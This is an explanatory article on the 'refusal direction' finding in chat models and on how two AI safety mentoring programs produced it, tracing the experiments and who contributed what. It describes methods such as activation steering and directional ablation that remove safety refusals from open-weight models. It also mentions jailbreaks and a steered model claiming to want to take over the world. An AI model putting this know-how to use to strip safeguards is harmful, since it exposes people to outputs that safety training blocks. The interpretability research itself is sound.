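# The Refusal Direction: An Interpretability Result from a Mentored Fellowship Program

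## Refusal, directions in activation space and the two mentoring programs

The refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's internal activations that the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on. A chat model is a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions in dialogue. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

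The work came out of two mentoring programs for people entering AI safety research. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in 2023 in SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which is part-time, and the project continued that winter in MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a full-time fellowship. Arditi and six coauthors published the final version at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Neel Nanda, who supervised the MATS stage, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. In a later comment on the team's April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, he called the paper his most cited from MATS, with more than 400 citations. MATS as a whole counts over 19,000 citations for more than 220 publications, an average of about 86 each.

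### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on the web. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, and often on human judgments of which reply is better, until it answers as an assistant would. Safety fine-tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that". In practice, developers often combine instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning by training on one mixture of data.

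None of this training gives the model an explicit rule. The model has to generalize from examples to requests the developers never wrote down, and it sometimes complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. A jailbreak, which is any means of getting a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, exploits the first kind of error. The second kind is called over-refusal. For example, a model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process because the question resembles requests it learned to decline.

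The forum post treats refusal as a behaviour that develops exclusively in fine-tuning, which is probably too strong. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post from September 2024, reported refusals from models that had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning may strengthen something already present after pretraining. The forum post also cites research suggesting that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, shifting activations towards particular regions instead of creating new mechanisms. If so, it is less surprising that refusal depends on a single direction.

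A user of a commercial chatbot sees only the text that goes in and comes out. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights), run the model on their own hardware, and record or overwrite any intermediate value. This access lets a student with no position at an AI company experiment on the mechanism behind refusal, but it also lets anyone alter the model, including the effects of its safety training. By 2023 researchers had already shown that cheap further training on harmful examples undoes safety fine-tuning. The developers of every model in the forum post had also released the base version, which never had safety training.

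### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A chat model splits the prompt "How do I forge a signature?" into tokens, roughly one for each word and one for the question mark. The chat format adds a few marker tokens to show that the user's turn has ended and the reply should begin. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token. In Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries.

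The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In research on refusal, an activation is usually the value of the stream at one position after a particular layer, such as the 4,096 numbers at the position of "forge" after layer 15. The attention heads in each layer carry information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, while the rest of the layer works on each position separately.

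Because the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, the choice of position matters. In a question about how to forge a signature, the activations at "How" cannot yet contain information about forgery. At "forge", the model may represent a crime or a blacksmith's work, and the meaning stays ambiguous until "signature". By the markers after the question mark, the model has processed the whole request, and from the last marker it produces the first token of its reply, which may be "Sorry" or "To". Accordingly, the forum post reports that activations at the last token position work well for most models, though another position at the end of the instruction works better for some.

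The content of the stream also changes from layer to layer. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives a rough picture in which early layers hold little more than the individual tokens, middle layers add more abstract features of the text, and late layers convert those features into the words of the output. A feature such as "this request calls for a refusal" would then most plausibly appear in the middle layers.

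### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Every activation has a component along the arrow, which is a single number measuring how far the activation extends in that direction. According to the linear-direction hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions. "Negative sentiment" and "text in French" would each have their own direction, and the size of the component along it would correspond to how strongly the concept is present.

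These directions rarely line up with single neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which MATS lists among its participants' research, starts from the observation that one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. The paper takes up the possible explanation that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. By the time of the refusal project, Nanda considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions.

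Still, the hypothesis leaves open whether refusal is one concept or many. A model could use separate, unrelated directions to refuse requests involving fraud, malware and harassment. Arditi and colleagues made the narrower and riskier claim that many kinds of harmful requests activate the same feature, and that this feature causes the model to refuse.

Finding a direction that correlates with a behaviour is much easier than showing that the behaviour depends on it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary, tone and subject, and any of those differences can separate their activations. The forum post gives an example from 2023, when Zou and colleagues extracted "harmfulness" directions from a chat model, Vicuna 13B. These directions sorted harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. The researchers then appended jailbreak suffixes, strings of text that get a model to comply.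 The refusal rate changed, but the directions still classified prompts about as well as before, so they did not predict whether the model would refuse.

*StefanHex's Shortform* uses true and false statements to explain why even an excellent classifier can find the wrong direction. The direction that best separates the two groups is tilted away from the one along which the model represents truth, because a good classifier also compensates for other features that vary within each group. Subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other recovers the truth direction, at least in an idealized case where the other features are uncorrelated with truth. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour needs the truth direction, even if it is slightly worse at telling the two groups apart.

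Showing that a direction causes refusal requires intervening on it. If refusal depends on the direction, removing it should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse prompts it has no reason to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions and confirmed them. These results don't establish what the direction represents, and the researchers make no claim about that. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human name. Much of the mechanism is also unexplained. A later study, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, divides refusal into steps and finds two of them poorly understood: how the model computes the refusal signal from the prompt, and how that signal turns into the text of a refusal.

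### Four techniques

The refusal project began with activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "How do I forge a signature?", which it refuses, and "How do I write a signature?", which it answers. She then copies one piece of the first run into the second, such as the output of a single attention head at a single position. If the model now refuses, that piece carries something that matters for refusal. Repeating this over many pieces gives a map of the parts involved, which researchers call a circuit.

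To find a direction by difference in means, a researcher averages the activations at one layer and one position over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for a set of harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first. Individual activations also reflect each prompt's topic, such as forgery or malware, but averaging over a varied set mostly removes these effects and leaves what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. The result is only a candidate for the refusal direction, since harmful prompts may share several things.

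Activation addition, also called steering, adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from just one pair of prompts, taking the difference between a model's activations on "Love" and on "Hate", and used it to shift generated text from negative to positive sentiment. Their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, is also on MATS's list.

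Directional ablation sets an activation's component along a chosen direction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On a map, ablating north would move every town onto one east-west line without changing how far east it lies. In Llama 2 7B, this removes one of 4,096 dimensions. If the model then stops refusing but keeps its other abilities, refusal depended fairly specifically on that direction. If the model gets worse at everything, the direction had a more general role.

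Addition and ablation complement each other because either can mislead alone. Adding a large enough vector may make a model refuse through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary prompts. Ablation may seem to have no effect when a second mechanism compensates for the one removed.

### SPAR and MATS

SPAR grew out of university student groups. In spring 2023, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants, as its organizers describe in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)*. By that autumn, when the refusal project started, groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran the program jointly. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett invited senior graduate students, faculty and professionals to advise, and undergraduates and junior graduate students to take part. SPAR has since opened to people outside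 universities and is now run by Kairos, an organization that supports newcomers to AI safety. According to *SPAR Spring 2026*, projects are remote, last three months and typically take 5 to 20 hours a week. That round advertised more than 130 projects and required no earlier research experience. Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar.

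MATS takes far more of a participant's time, at 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in person in Berkeley or London, with a possible funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Participants, formerly called scholars and now called fellows, work in streams, each led by one mentor or a small team of mentors with their own research agenda. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from research groups such as Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager on the program's staff. By MATS's count, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, including 63 in the winter 2023–24 cohort, which had 20 mentors. The refusal project continued in that cohort.

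People move between the two programs. Nina Panickssery, who guided the refusal project in SPAR and is listed as Nina Rimsky on the first version of the paper, was a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023, when she worked on steering Llama 2 with activation addition. SPAR's Berkeley organizers argued that year that although MATS usually reserved its streams for well-established researchers, graduate students and some MATS scholars with exciting project ideas could guide a team of undergraduates.

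## 2023: the search for a refusal circuit in Llama 2

Nina Panickssery had the idea of a refusal direction before the refusal project began. In their contribution statement, Arditi and colleagues credit her with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction and with advising the first stage of the project, an attempt to trace the mechanism of refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. She had been a MATS scholar herself only months earlier, mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Before that, she was a software engineer at Stripe, according to her MATS profile.

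### A vector from multiple-choice answers

Developers usually test safety fine-tuning by searching for prompts that defeat it, but they can never try them all. In August 2023, Panickssery (2023), in *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering*, suggested changing the model's activations instead. If adding a small vector to the activations produces the unwanted behaviour, some unusual prompt could probably produce it too. If no small vector does, that would be stronger evidence of safety than a list of failed prompts. A reader asked in the comments how to calibrate the test by relating a vector's strength to an amount of adversarial prompting effort.

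To build the vector, Panickssery had Claude 2 and GPT-4 write questions that a chat model should decline, such as how to cheat on a school exam without getting caught. Each question came with a refusing answer and a complying one, which a script turned into options A and B. She then compared Llama 2's activations on the two answers. The activations for refusing and complying answers formed separate clusters from about layer 10 of 32. The clusters for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, appeared at about layer 14, which she took as a possible sign that refusal is a simpler or shallower concept.

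Subtracting the vector changed the model's replies, but most of her examples are harmless questions. When she asked whether it liked cereal, the unmodified model replied that it had no taste buds, while the steered model claimed to enjoy cereal every morning. The steered model also claimed to be conscious, to feel sadness and to want to take over the world. Subtracting the vector at some layers made it list stereotypes that it normally declines to describe. The vector clearly affected the "I'm just an AI" disclaimers that Llama 2 attaches to questions about its opinions and personality. It is harder to tell from these examples whether the vector had much effect on requests like the one about the exam, even though she had built it from such requests.

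Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned the technique into a general method and measured it on seven behaviours. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two options, and they differ only in the letter at the end. For a set *D* of questions, the steering vector at layer *L* is

*v* = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*⁺) − *a*(*p*, *c*⁻)],

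where *p* is the question, *c*⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, *c*⁻ is the other letter, and *a* is the activation at that letter in layer *L*. This is a difference in means over matched pairs. For refusal the team used 408 pairs and tested the vector on 50 further questions, first with the options and then without them. In the second case GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each free-text reply showed the behaviour.

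| Llama 2 7B Chat | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice (probability of the refusing option) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, free text (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Preference for immediate rewards, free text (0–10) | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Willingness to accept correction, free text (0–10) | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |

The refusal vector worked well on multiple-choice questions but had no measurable effect on free text, although vectors for other behaviours did. Larger vectors might have done more, but Panickssery and colleagues kept them moderate because large ones degraded the text. Their refusal results don't support their general conclusion that the method carries over to open-ended text. Arditi and colleagues later described the refusal result as a success in multiple choice and a failure in long-form replies, which matches the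 data.

The design of the pairs may explain the failure. Both prompts in a pair contain the same forbidden question, so whatever the model has computed about the question's harmfulness cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the difference between having picked the refusing option and having picked the complying one. A model about to begin a free-text reply hasn't picked anything yet. If this is right, the 2023 vector left out much of what triggers a refusal. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

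The paper gave the refusal project some useful leads. Vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version on multiple-choice questions, which fits later reports that base models already refuse some requests. The team also compared the refusal vector with the activations at each token of a reply. The activations had a positive component along the vector for phrases such as "I cannot help" and a negative one for words describing the forbidden act. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and MATS lists it as a result of Panickssery's time in the program.

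### The experiments in SPAR

Under Panickssery's guidance, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso instead looked for the circuit that turns an inappropriate request into a refusal. They described their first results in a December 2023 forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*.

The researchers started with 32 prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object. Half named a harmful object, such as a bomb, a gun or a virus, and half a harmless one, such as a pie, a sandwich or a teddy bear. Because the wording was otherwise identical, any difference in the model's behaviour had to come from the object. They also padded the prompts so that the last token of each object fell at the same position, which let them copy activations from one prompt to another position by position.

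Next they needed a number for refusal, since reading thousands of replies would have been slow. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Arditi and Obeso took the logits for the first token of the reply and defined

refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure").

The score was high for all the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones, with a clean gap between the groups.

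They then patched the residual stream from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless prompt, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how much the refusal score rose. Patching had large effects in two regions, both expected. Patching the object's position in an early layer effectively replaces the word "pie" with "bomb". Patching the last position in a late layer replaces the output itself, just before the model produces its first token.

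A third region, in layers 5 to 15, surprised Arditi and Obeso. It was at an opening bracket, the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. The bracket is the same in every prompt, but some attention heads had evidently written information about the request there. When they patched only this position in a single layer, the model still recognized that the request was about a pie but treated the pie as dangerous, refusing to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item".

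They patched smaller pieces to find where the signal came from. Most of the effect at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. When they patched those heads one at a time, six had effects above a threshold of 0.005. That threshold is low if the scale is the same as on the residual stream map, where 1 meant a complete refusal.

Patching all six heads together partly worked. The model said it was happy to help with the pie, then warned that it couldn't provide a recipe with illegal ingredients "such as drugs or underage labor". When the two researchers doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright but still gave general tips on making pies. With the same doubling, it refused to explain a fishing rod, saying that someone might fish without a licence, and a teddy bear, saying that it would not help to create "any other living being".

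Patching the heads changed whether the model treated the request as harmful, but not what it took the request to be about, and the model then invented reasons to fit. Arditi and Obeso inferred that the activations represent a request's harmfulness separately from its subject. They proposed that early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute a "harmfulness feature" from it, and later layers combine the two into an answer or a refusal.

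The evidence for this was thin, as they acknowledged. Every harmful prompt asked for a dangerous object, so the experiments covered no fraud, harassment or hate speech. Preliminary tests with other prompt templates gave similar results, with four heads common to all of them. But more templates wouldn't distinguish a signal for "this is harmful" from a signal for "I am going to refuse", because the model refused all the harmful prompts and answered all the harmless ones.

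### Enough to cause refusal, but not needed for it

The patching so far ran only from harmful prompts into harmless ones. A reader asked in the comments whether the reverse worked. Arditi and Obeso had tried replacing the six heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless prompt. They had also tried ablating the heads, which removes their contribution. The model still refused strongly in both cases.

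So the six heads could cause a refusal, but refusals didn't depend on them. Arditi and Obeso concluded that other pathways in the model also trigger refusal. This was bad news for anyone looking for a circuit, because it meant that the six heads were only one part of the mechanism, and the experiments didn't show how many other parts there were.

The same post reports a side result that mattered later. For each of the six heads, they took the difference between its mean outputs on the harmful and harmless prompts. These differences pointed in similar directions, so they averaged the six into one vector, which they called a "refusal direction". Adding the vector made the model refuse a request about a smoothie. Subtracting it suppressed the model's refusal of a request for a weapon, which ablating the heads had failed to do.

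This makes sense if the other pathways write along the same direction. Ablating six heads removes only what those heads contribute, whereas subtracting a vector from the residual stream changes the total from all parts of the model. But a fixed subtraction can also overshoot, pushing the activations to values they never take on ordinary prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises a related objection to contrastive activation addition, which adds the same vector however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the vector's size. The SPAR experiments also offered a few sample replies as evidence, with no refusal rates over a large set of requests.

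One reader doubted that the six heads carried a single signal, because he saw no reason for a model to use six heads if one would do. He suspected that each head represented a slightly different kind of harm and that together they made a good classifier. The similarity of the six directions is only weak evidence against this, since all 16 harmful prompts concerned the same kind of harm.

### A simpler behaviour with a messy circuit

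Another study of Llama 2 from the same month suggests that the difficulty wasn't specific to refusal. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the model to complete a factual statement truthfully but banned one word. If the banned word is "California", the model can't correctly complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". On average, banning the right answer cut the odds of the model giving it by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with banning a wrong one. A programmer could write this rule in one line of code, so it seemed a good candidate for a small, readable circuit.

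The team split Llama 2 7B Chat into 1,057 components: the initial token embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 blocks, one per layer, that process each position separately. They ranked the components by how much each one's direct contribution to the output suppressed the banned answer. They then copied the contributions of the top-ranked components from prompts that banned the right answer into prompts that banned a wrong one. The abstract of *Forbidden Facts* on the NeurIPS site reports that 41 components were enough to reproduce the full effect, and the later version of the paper lowers the number to 35, of which 28 are attention heads. Like the evidence for the six refusal heads, this result shows which components are enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether they are necessary.

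The 35 components, out of 1,057, had little in common. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the banned word, while the twelfth most important component, also a head, gave it 0.04%. A head outside the 35 gave the banned word more attention than the twelfth component did and suppressed it more strongly. Wang and colleagues put what they call a moderate amount of effort into working out why the important heads attend where they do, but couldn't fully explain any of them.

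Some of the heads also relied on crude heuristics. One tended to attend to "California" whether or not the word was banned. The team exploited this by banning the irrelevant word "floor" and telling the model in its instructions that it was an assistant "from California". The probability of the correct answer about the bridge fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top response.

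They offered two possible explanations for the messy results. Llama 2 may be too weak to have learned the clean rule, in which case stronger models might be easier to understand. Or researchers may be describing the model in the wrong "basis", dividing it into units that don't match the way it computes, much as decompiling a program into a language it wasn't written in makes it unreadable.

The second possibility fits what happened in SPAR, where the list of heads was incomplete but the direction those heads wrote along could both induce and suppress refusal. At the end of 2023, though, Arditi and Obeso still planned to map the circuit in finer detail. They dropped that plan only after the project moved to MATS.

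## January to April 2024: the change of plan and what supervision contributed

Arditi and Obeso's plan to find a more detailed refusal circuit lasted a few months at most. In the April 2024 forum post, the team wrote that standard methods had given them "the rough outlines of a circuit" but that they had struggled to learn much about refusal from it.

By then they had gone beyond ordinary activation patching. Path patching copies an activation along one connection between two parts of a model, so it tests a single link in a circuit. Attribution patching estimates the effects of many patches at once, without running the model again for each one. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso had named a variant of attribution patching as their next step, so they seem to have tried at least part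 of their plan before giving it up.

Arditi wasn't sceptical of circuits at first. When Wang and colleagues suggested that word suppression in Llama 2 might be impossible to explain in simpler terms, Arditi replied that their own results suggested otherwise, since they had identified a faulty heuristic the model really used and had predicted from it that mentioning California would mislead the model. In the April post, Arditi's team reported no comparable prediction from the refusal circuit.

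### From components to features

The team switched from looking for the parts of the model that cause refusal to studying what those parts write into the residual stream. They now hypothesized that a single feature, shared by many kinds of harmful prompts, puts the model in what they called a "should refuse" mode.

This made the problem much smaller. If every pathway to refusal writes along one direction, a researcher doesn't need to find them all.

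Nanda later called this "a fallback idea that Andy came up with using some of his partial results", but didn't specify which results. The most likely candidate is the vector from the SPAR experiments, which had suppressed a refusal when subtracted. If so, the team already had most of the idea in December 2023, when it was still planning to look for a finer circuit.

The SPAR work lacked a reliable way to remove the signal. Suppose the activations on two harmful prompts have components of 4 and 10 along the refusal direction. Subtracting 7 from both leaves −3 and 3. The second prompt still carries some of the signal, and the first now has a negative value that may have been rare in training. Directional ablation sets both components to 0, regardless of their original size.

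Arditi explained the difference with a rough mental model, which he said might be wrong. Some features are continuous, such as sentiment, which ranges from very bad to very good, so pushing the activations either way along the direction works well. Refusal may be more like a switch. Adding the direction turns it on and removing the direction turns it off, so pushing further the opposite way makes less sense.

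In line with this, Arditi said the team could easily induce refusal by adding a vector, but subtracting the refusal direction at particular layers did not reliably prevent refusals while keeping the text coherent. Panickssery similarly described her August 2023 method as an early variant that made the text too incoherent to be useful. Ablation solved this problem for the team. Arditi pointed to precedents for the technique, in which researchers had erased grammatical categories and gender from a model's activations to see what depended on them.

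The team changed its plan sometime between the December post and 27 April 2024, when it published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Nobody on the team has given a date for the change.

In the comments on that post, Nanda described the work as primarily interpretability research, not directly safety research. The team wanted to test its methods and its understanding of models by seeing whether knowledge of a model's internals could be useful on a real task. Getting a model to stop refusing is a good test because failure is obvious, whereas a researcher can wrongly persuade herself that a circuit diagram makes sense.

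He already assumed that most concepts were single directions, so he "didn't think the paper was that big a deal". He later wrote that he had been wrong. In hindsight, he thought the application had drawn attention because many people had never come across the idea of concepts as directions, and this was a vivid demonstration of it.

### Who did what

The team published two statements of who contributed what, one with the forum post in April and one with the paper in June. They agree on the main points, and the second gives more detail.

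| Author | Work on the project | Place in the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Arditi | Discovered that ablating one direction stops refusal; ran the experiments with Obeso; wrote most of the forum post | SPAR participant, then MATS scholar |
| Oscar Obeso | Ran the experiments with Arditi; wrote the post's section on visualizing activations | SPAR participant |
| Aaquib Syed | Ran early tests of whether changes along a direction affect behaviour | MATS scholar |
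| Daniel Paleka | Helped test whether the altered models still write coherently; helped write the paper | None on this project |
| Nina Panickssery | First proposed extracting a refusal direction; advised the first stage | SPAR mentor; earlier a MATS scholar |
| Wes Gurnee | Advised on methods and experiments; helped write and frame the paper | Co-supervisor in MATS; earlier a MATS scholar |
| Neel Nanda | Main supervisor; gave guidance and feedback throughout | MATS mentor |

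According to the paper, Arditi and Obeso began the project in SPAR under Panickssery, and Arditi and Syed continued it in MATS under Nanda. The common description of the paper as a MATS result is therefore incomplete. In the April post, the team introduced the work as a product of Nanda's stream, with co-supervision from Gurnee, and mentioned SPAR only in the contribution statement at the end. MATS lists two fellows, Syed and Arditi, on its page for the paper and doesn't mention SPAR.

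Only Arditi took part in both programs. Obeso ran the experiments with him but was not a MATS scholar. The other four authors were in neither program while they worked on refusal, although two of them, Panickssery and Gurnee, had been through MATS before. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, Gurnee was in the winter 2022–23 cohort, where Nanda supervised his work on separating concepts that overlap in a model's activations. A year later, he was helping to supervise Nanda's next scholars while finishing a PhD at MIT. In all, four of the seven authors had been MATS scholars at some point, two of them while working on this paper.

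Paleka and Panickssery didn't co-author the April post, but they are thanked in it for conversations and review. Readers noticed that the post had no proper test of whether the models still wrote sensible text after the intervention. This mattered because a model that produces nonsense doesn't refuse either. Arditi agreed in the comments that the paper would need more thorough evaluations of coherence, and Paleka later helped run them.

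### The winter 2023–24 cohort

MATS accepted 63 of its 429 applicants that winter, about 15%. Mentors set their own tests, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, working on a small open problem in interpretability and then to show him their work. He still relied on this kind of test in the following round, when he described his process as "heavily based on a work task", with no interviews, in a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

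Nanda's stream also had a remote training phase, which the others lacked. He admitted 30 people, along with 14 auditors who knew they could not go further. For three weeks they watched him do research live, attended lectures, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda chose ten of the 30 for the research phase, mainly on the results of the sprint. Funding covered stipends of $4,800 each for 24 trainees, and another 15 took part without a stipend.

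Pairs that Nanda accepted carried on with their sprint projects in the research phase. The contribution statements don't mention the sprint, so Arditi and Syed may not have been one of these pairs, and refusal may not have been their sprint project. Arditi already had refusal as a SPAR project with a different partner, so he could have brought it into MATS during the sprint or afterwards. He also worked with members of the stream on at least one other problem, a group project to train sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many candidate features) on a model that plays the board game Othello. Another researcher published first, and Arditi commented that his group had found "extremely similar results" and no longer saw a need to write them up. It is unclear whether the group did this work during the training phase or later.

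The research phase ran from 8 January to 15 March 2024 at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley where many scholars both lived and worked. Halfway through, each scholar had to submit a written research plan, and the phase ended with two days of ten-minute talks. An extension from 1 April to 19 July gave scholars time to turn their projects into publications. MATS had accepted 36 of the 50 applicants for the extension by the time it reported on the cohort, and more than half of those accepted worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office. The refusal team published its forum post six weeks after the research phase ended and its paper in June, both during the extension. Arditi and colleagues thank the staff of both Lighthaven and LISA, which suggests that members of the team worked in both places.

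Scholars across the cohort estimated how long their mentors spent communicating with them. The median was 2 hours a week, or about 20 hours over ten weeks, and the average was 3 hours a week. There is no separate figure for the refusal project, which had two supervisors. Mentors most often influenced a scholar's choice of project without assigning one outright.

MATS also employed research managers, who met scholars to discuss progress, obstacles and computing needs, and passed summaries to the mentors. Of 56 scholars who answered the final survey, 92% had met a manager at least once. The median scholar estimated that these meetings added ten productive hours over the whole phase, which is a modest gain. Scholars had to guess how productive they would have been without the meetings. Arditi and colleagues thank MATS staff for general support but don't describe what the staff did for the project.

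AI Safety Support, a charity, paid scholars who completed the program $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, while MATS provided housing and offices and reimbursed travel and computing costs. For the extension, scholars usually needed outside grants. Forty-two applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and 30 succeeded. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge both the charity and the fund, and thank Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, for computing resources. Obeso and Paleka were both at ETH, so this help probably came through them rather than MATS.

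### Which kinds of support mattered

The best-supported benefit is the chance to continue the project in a second program. SPAR ended with an incomplete circuit, a vector that had worked on a few sample requests and a list of next steps. By the team's own account, Arditi took that project into MATS, and Nanda says the successful idea came from partial results. If MATS had required a new topic, those results might never have gone further than a forum post.

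Full-time paid work probably mattered too, though the evidence is indirect. Ten weeks at 40 hours a week is 400 hours, compared with 65 to 260 hours for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week, SPAR's typical range today. Arditi listed himself on the paper as independent, so he had no university post or research job to support the work. It is less clear that he needed this stipend. When MATS surveyed earlier participants, 35% said they would have taken part unpaid, and the average minimum stipend they named was $2,160 a month. But the respondents had already joined the program and knew what it had done for them.

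Obeso and Arditi ran all the experiments in the April post, though Obeso was not a MATS scholar. This is evidence that a place in MATS was not essential. Obeso did benefit from the supervision that came with Arditi's place, since Nanda and Gurnee advised the whole team.

It is hard to say how much the supervisors' technical advice changed the result, because the contribution statements describe it only in general terms, as guidance, feedback and advice on methods. One specific example is in the comments on the April post, where Arditi replied to one of a reader's technical points that Gurnee had "brought this up before". The team's statement and Nanda both credit Arditi with the ablation idea, and nobody credits a supervisor with it. Panickssery, the mentor in SPAR, proposed extracting a refusal direction, which is the most specific technical idea that the team credits to a mentor.

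Supervisors can also help by letting a project change course. MATS wants scholars to learn, among other skills, when to stop or change a line of research. Scholars rated their own research judgment out of 10, where a 3 meant they were rarely confident about when to drop one direction for another, and they reported an average gain of 1.35 points over the program. The refusal team changed course, and Nanda kept supervising the project even though he thought the new result was fairly ordinary. The record doesn't show whether he encouraged the change or simply didn't object.

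Pressure to produce results may have mattered as much as permission to change plans. Scholars had ten weeks before they had to present their work, and at the end of the phase more than 60% of them named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Under those conditions, a simple result is more attractive than a circuit that keeps growing. This is a guess, and no one on the team has said that deadlines or publications influenced the decision.

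We can learn more from selection about who did the work than about what MATS added to it. Arditi had introduced himself on the forum as someone who had "recently become very interested in AI interpretability", but by December 2023 he and Obeso had published original experiments on refusal, so he could already do this kind of research before the research phase began. Selection did add a new colleague, Syed, who joined the project through MATS.

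Nanda and Gurnee edited the forum post, and Gurnee and Paleka helped write the paper. Nanda and Gurnee were experienced supervisors, but they didn't catch that the post lacked a section on related work. The team added one after readers complained, and Arditi took responsibility for the omission.

### What would probably have happened without MATS

At the start of the program, MATS asked the cohort what they would most likely have done that winter if it didn't exist. Twenty-four percent expected to do independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% to do it with one. 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and 13% would have taken classes. Further research was therefore a common alternative, but far from certain. Arditi's answer isn't public.

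Arditi and Obeso wrote in *Refusal mechanisms* that they hoped to build on their first results, and they listed other kinds of refusal and jailbreaks as subjects for further study. They also already had the vector, so trying to remove the direction completely instead of subtracting a fixed amount was a small step. Arditi seems to have taken it on his own initiative, and he might well have done so without MATS, though perhaps later. But he and Obeso might also have spent the spring on the circuit, or the project might have ended with SPAR.

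Other people were close to the same finding. Panickssery had been subtracting refusal vectors since August 2023. By April 2024 another research group had posted a demonstration of suppressed refusal online, although according to Arditi it covered only one prompt and one model. Many researchers already knew the general methods for finding and using directions, and anyone could download the models. Some version of the result would probably have appeared within a year or so.

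The paper itself is harder to imagine without MATS. Its claim rests on 13 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the one Arditi and Obeso had studied in SPAR. Tramèr's computing resources might have been available anyway, since Obeso was already at ETH. But the team would probably have had to run and check the experiments without Arditi's months of paid work, Syed's early tests or regular advice from Nanda and Gurnee. Most likely, a thorough paper would not have appeared by June 2024, and a narrower result on fewer models, or a similar result from another group, would have come later.

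## April to October 2024: the evidence that one direction mediates refusal

The word "mediated" in the paper's title comes from the study of cause and effect, where a mediator is a step through which a cause produces its outcome. For example, alcohol in the blood mediates the effect of drinking on reaction time. Arditi and colleagues claimed that a harmful request produces a refusal through one direction in the residual stream. They tested this by erasing the direction and by adding it.

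It reported both tests in April 2024, added further evaluations for a preprint in June, and revised the paper for NeurIPS in October.

### The vector and the two operations

Take one layer of a model and one token position after the end of the request, where the model has already read everything the user wrote. Call the activation there *x*. Averaging *x* over a set of harmful prompts gives a vector *μ*, and averaging it over a set of harmless prompts gives a vector *ν*. The difference-in-means vector is

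*r* = *μ* − *ν*.

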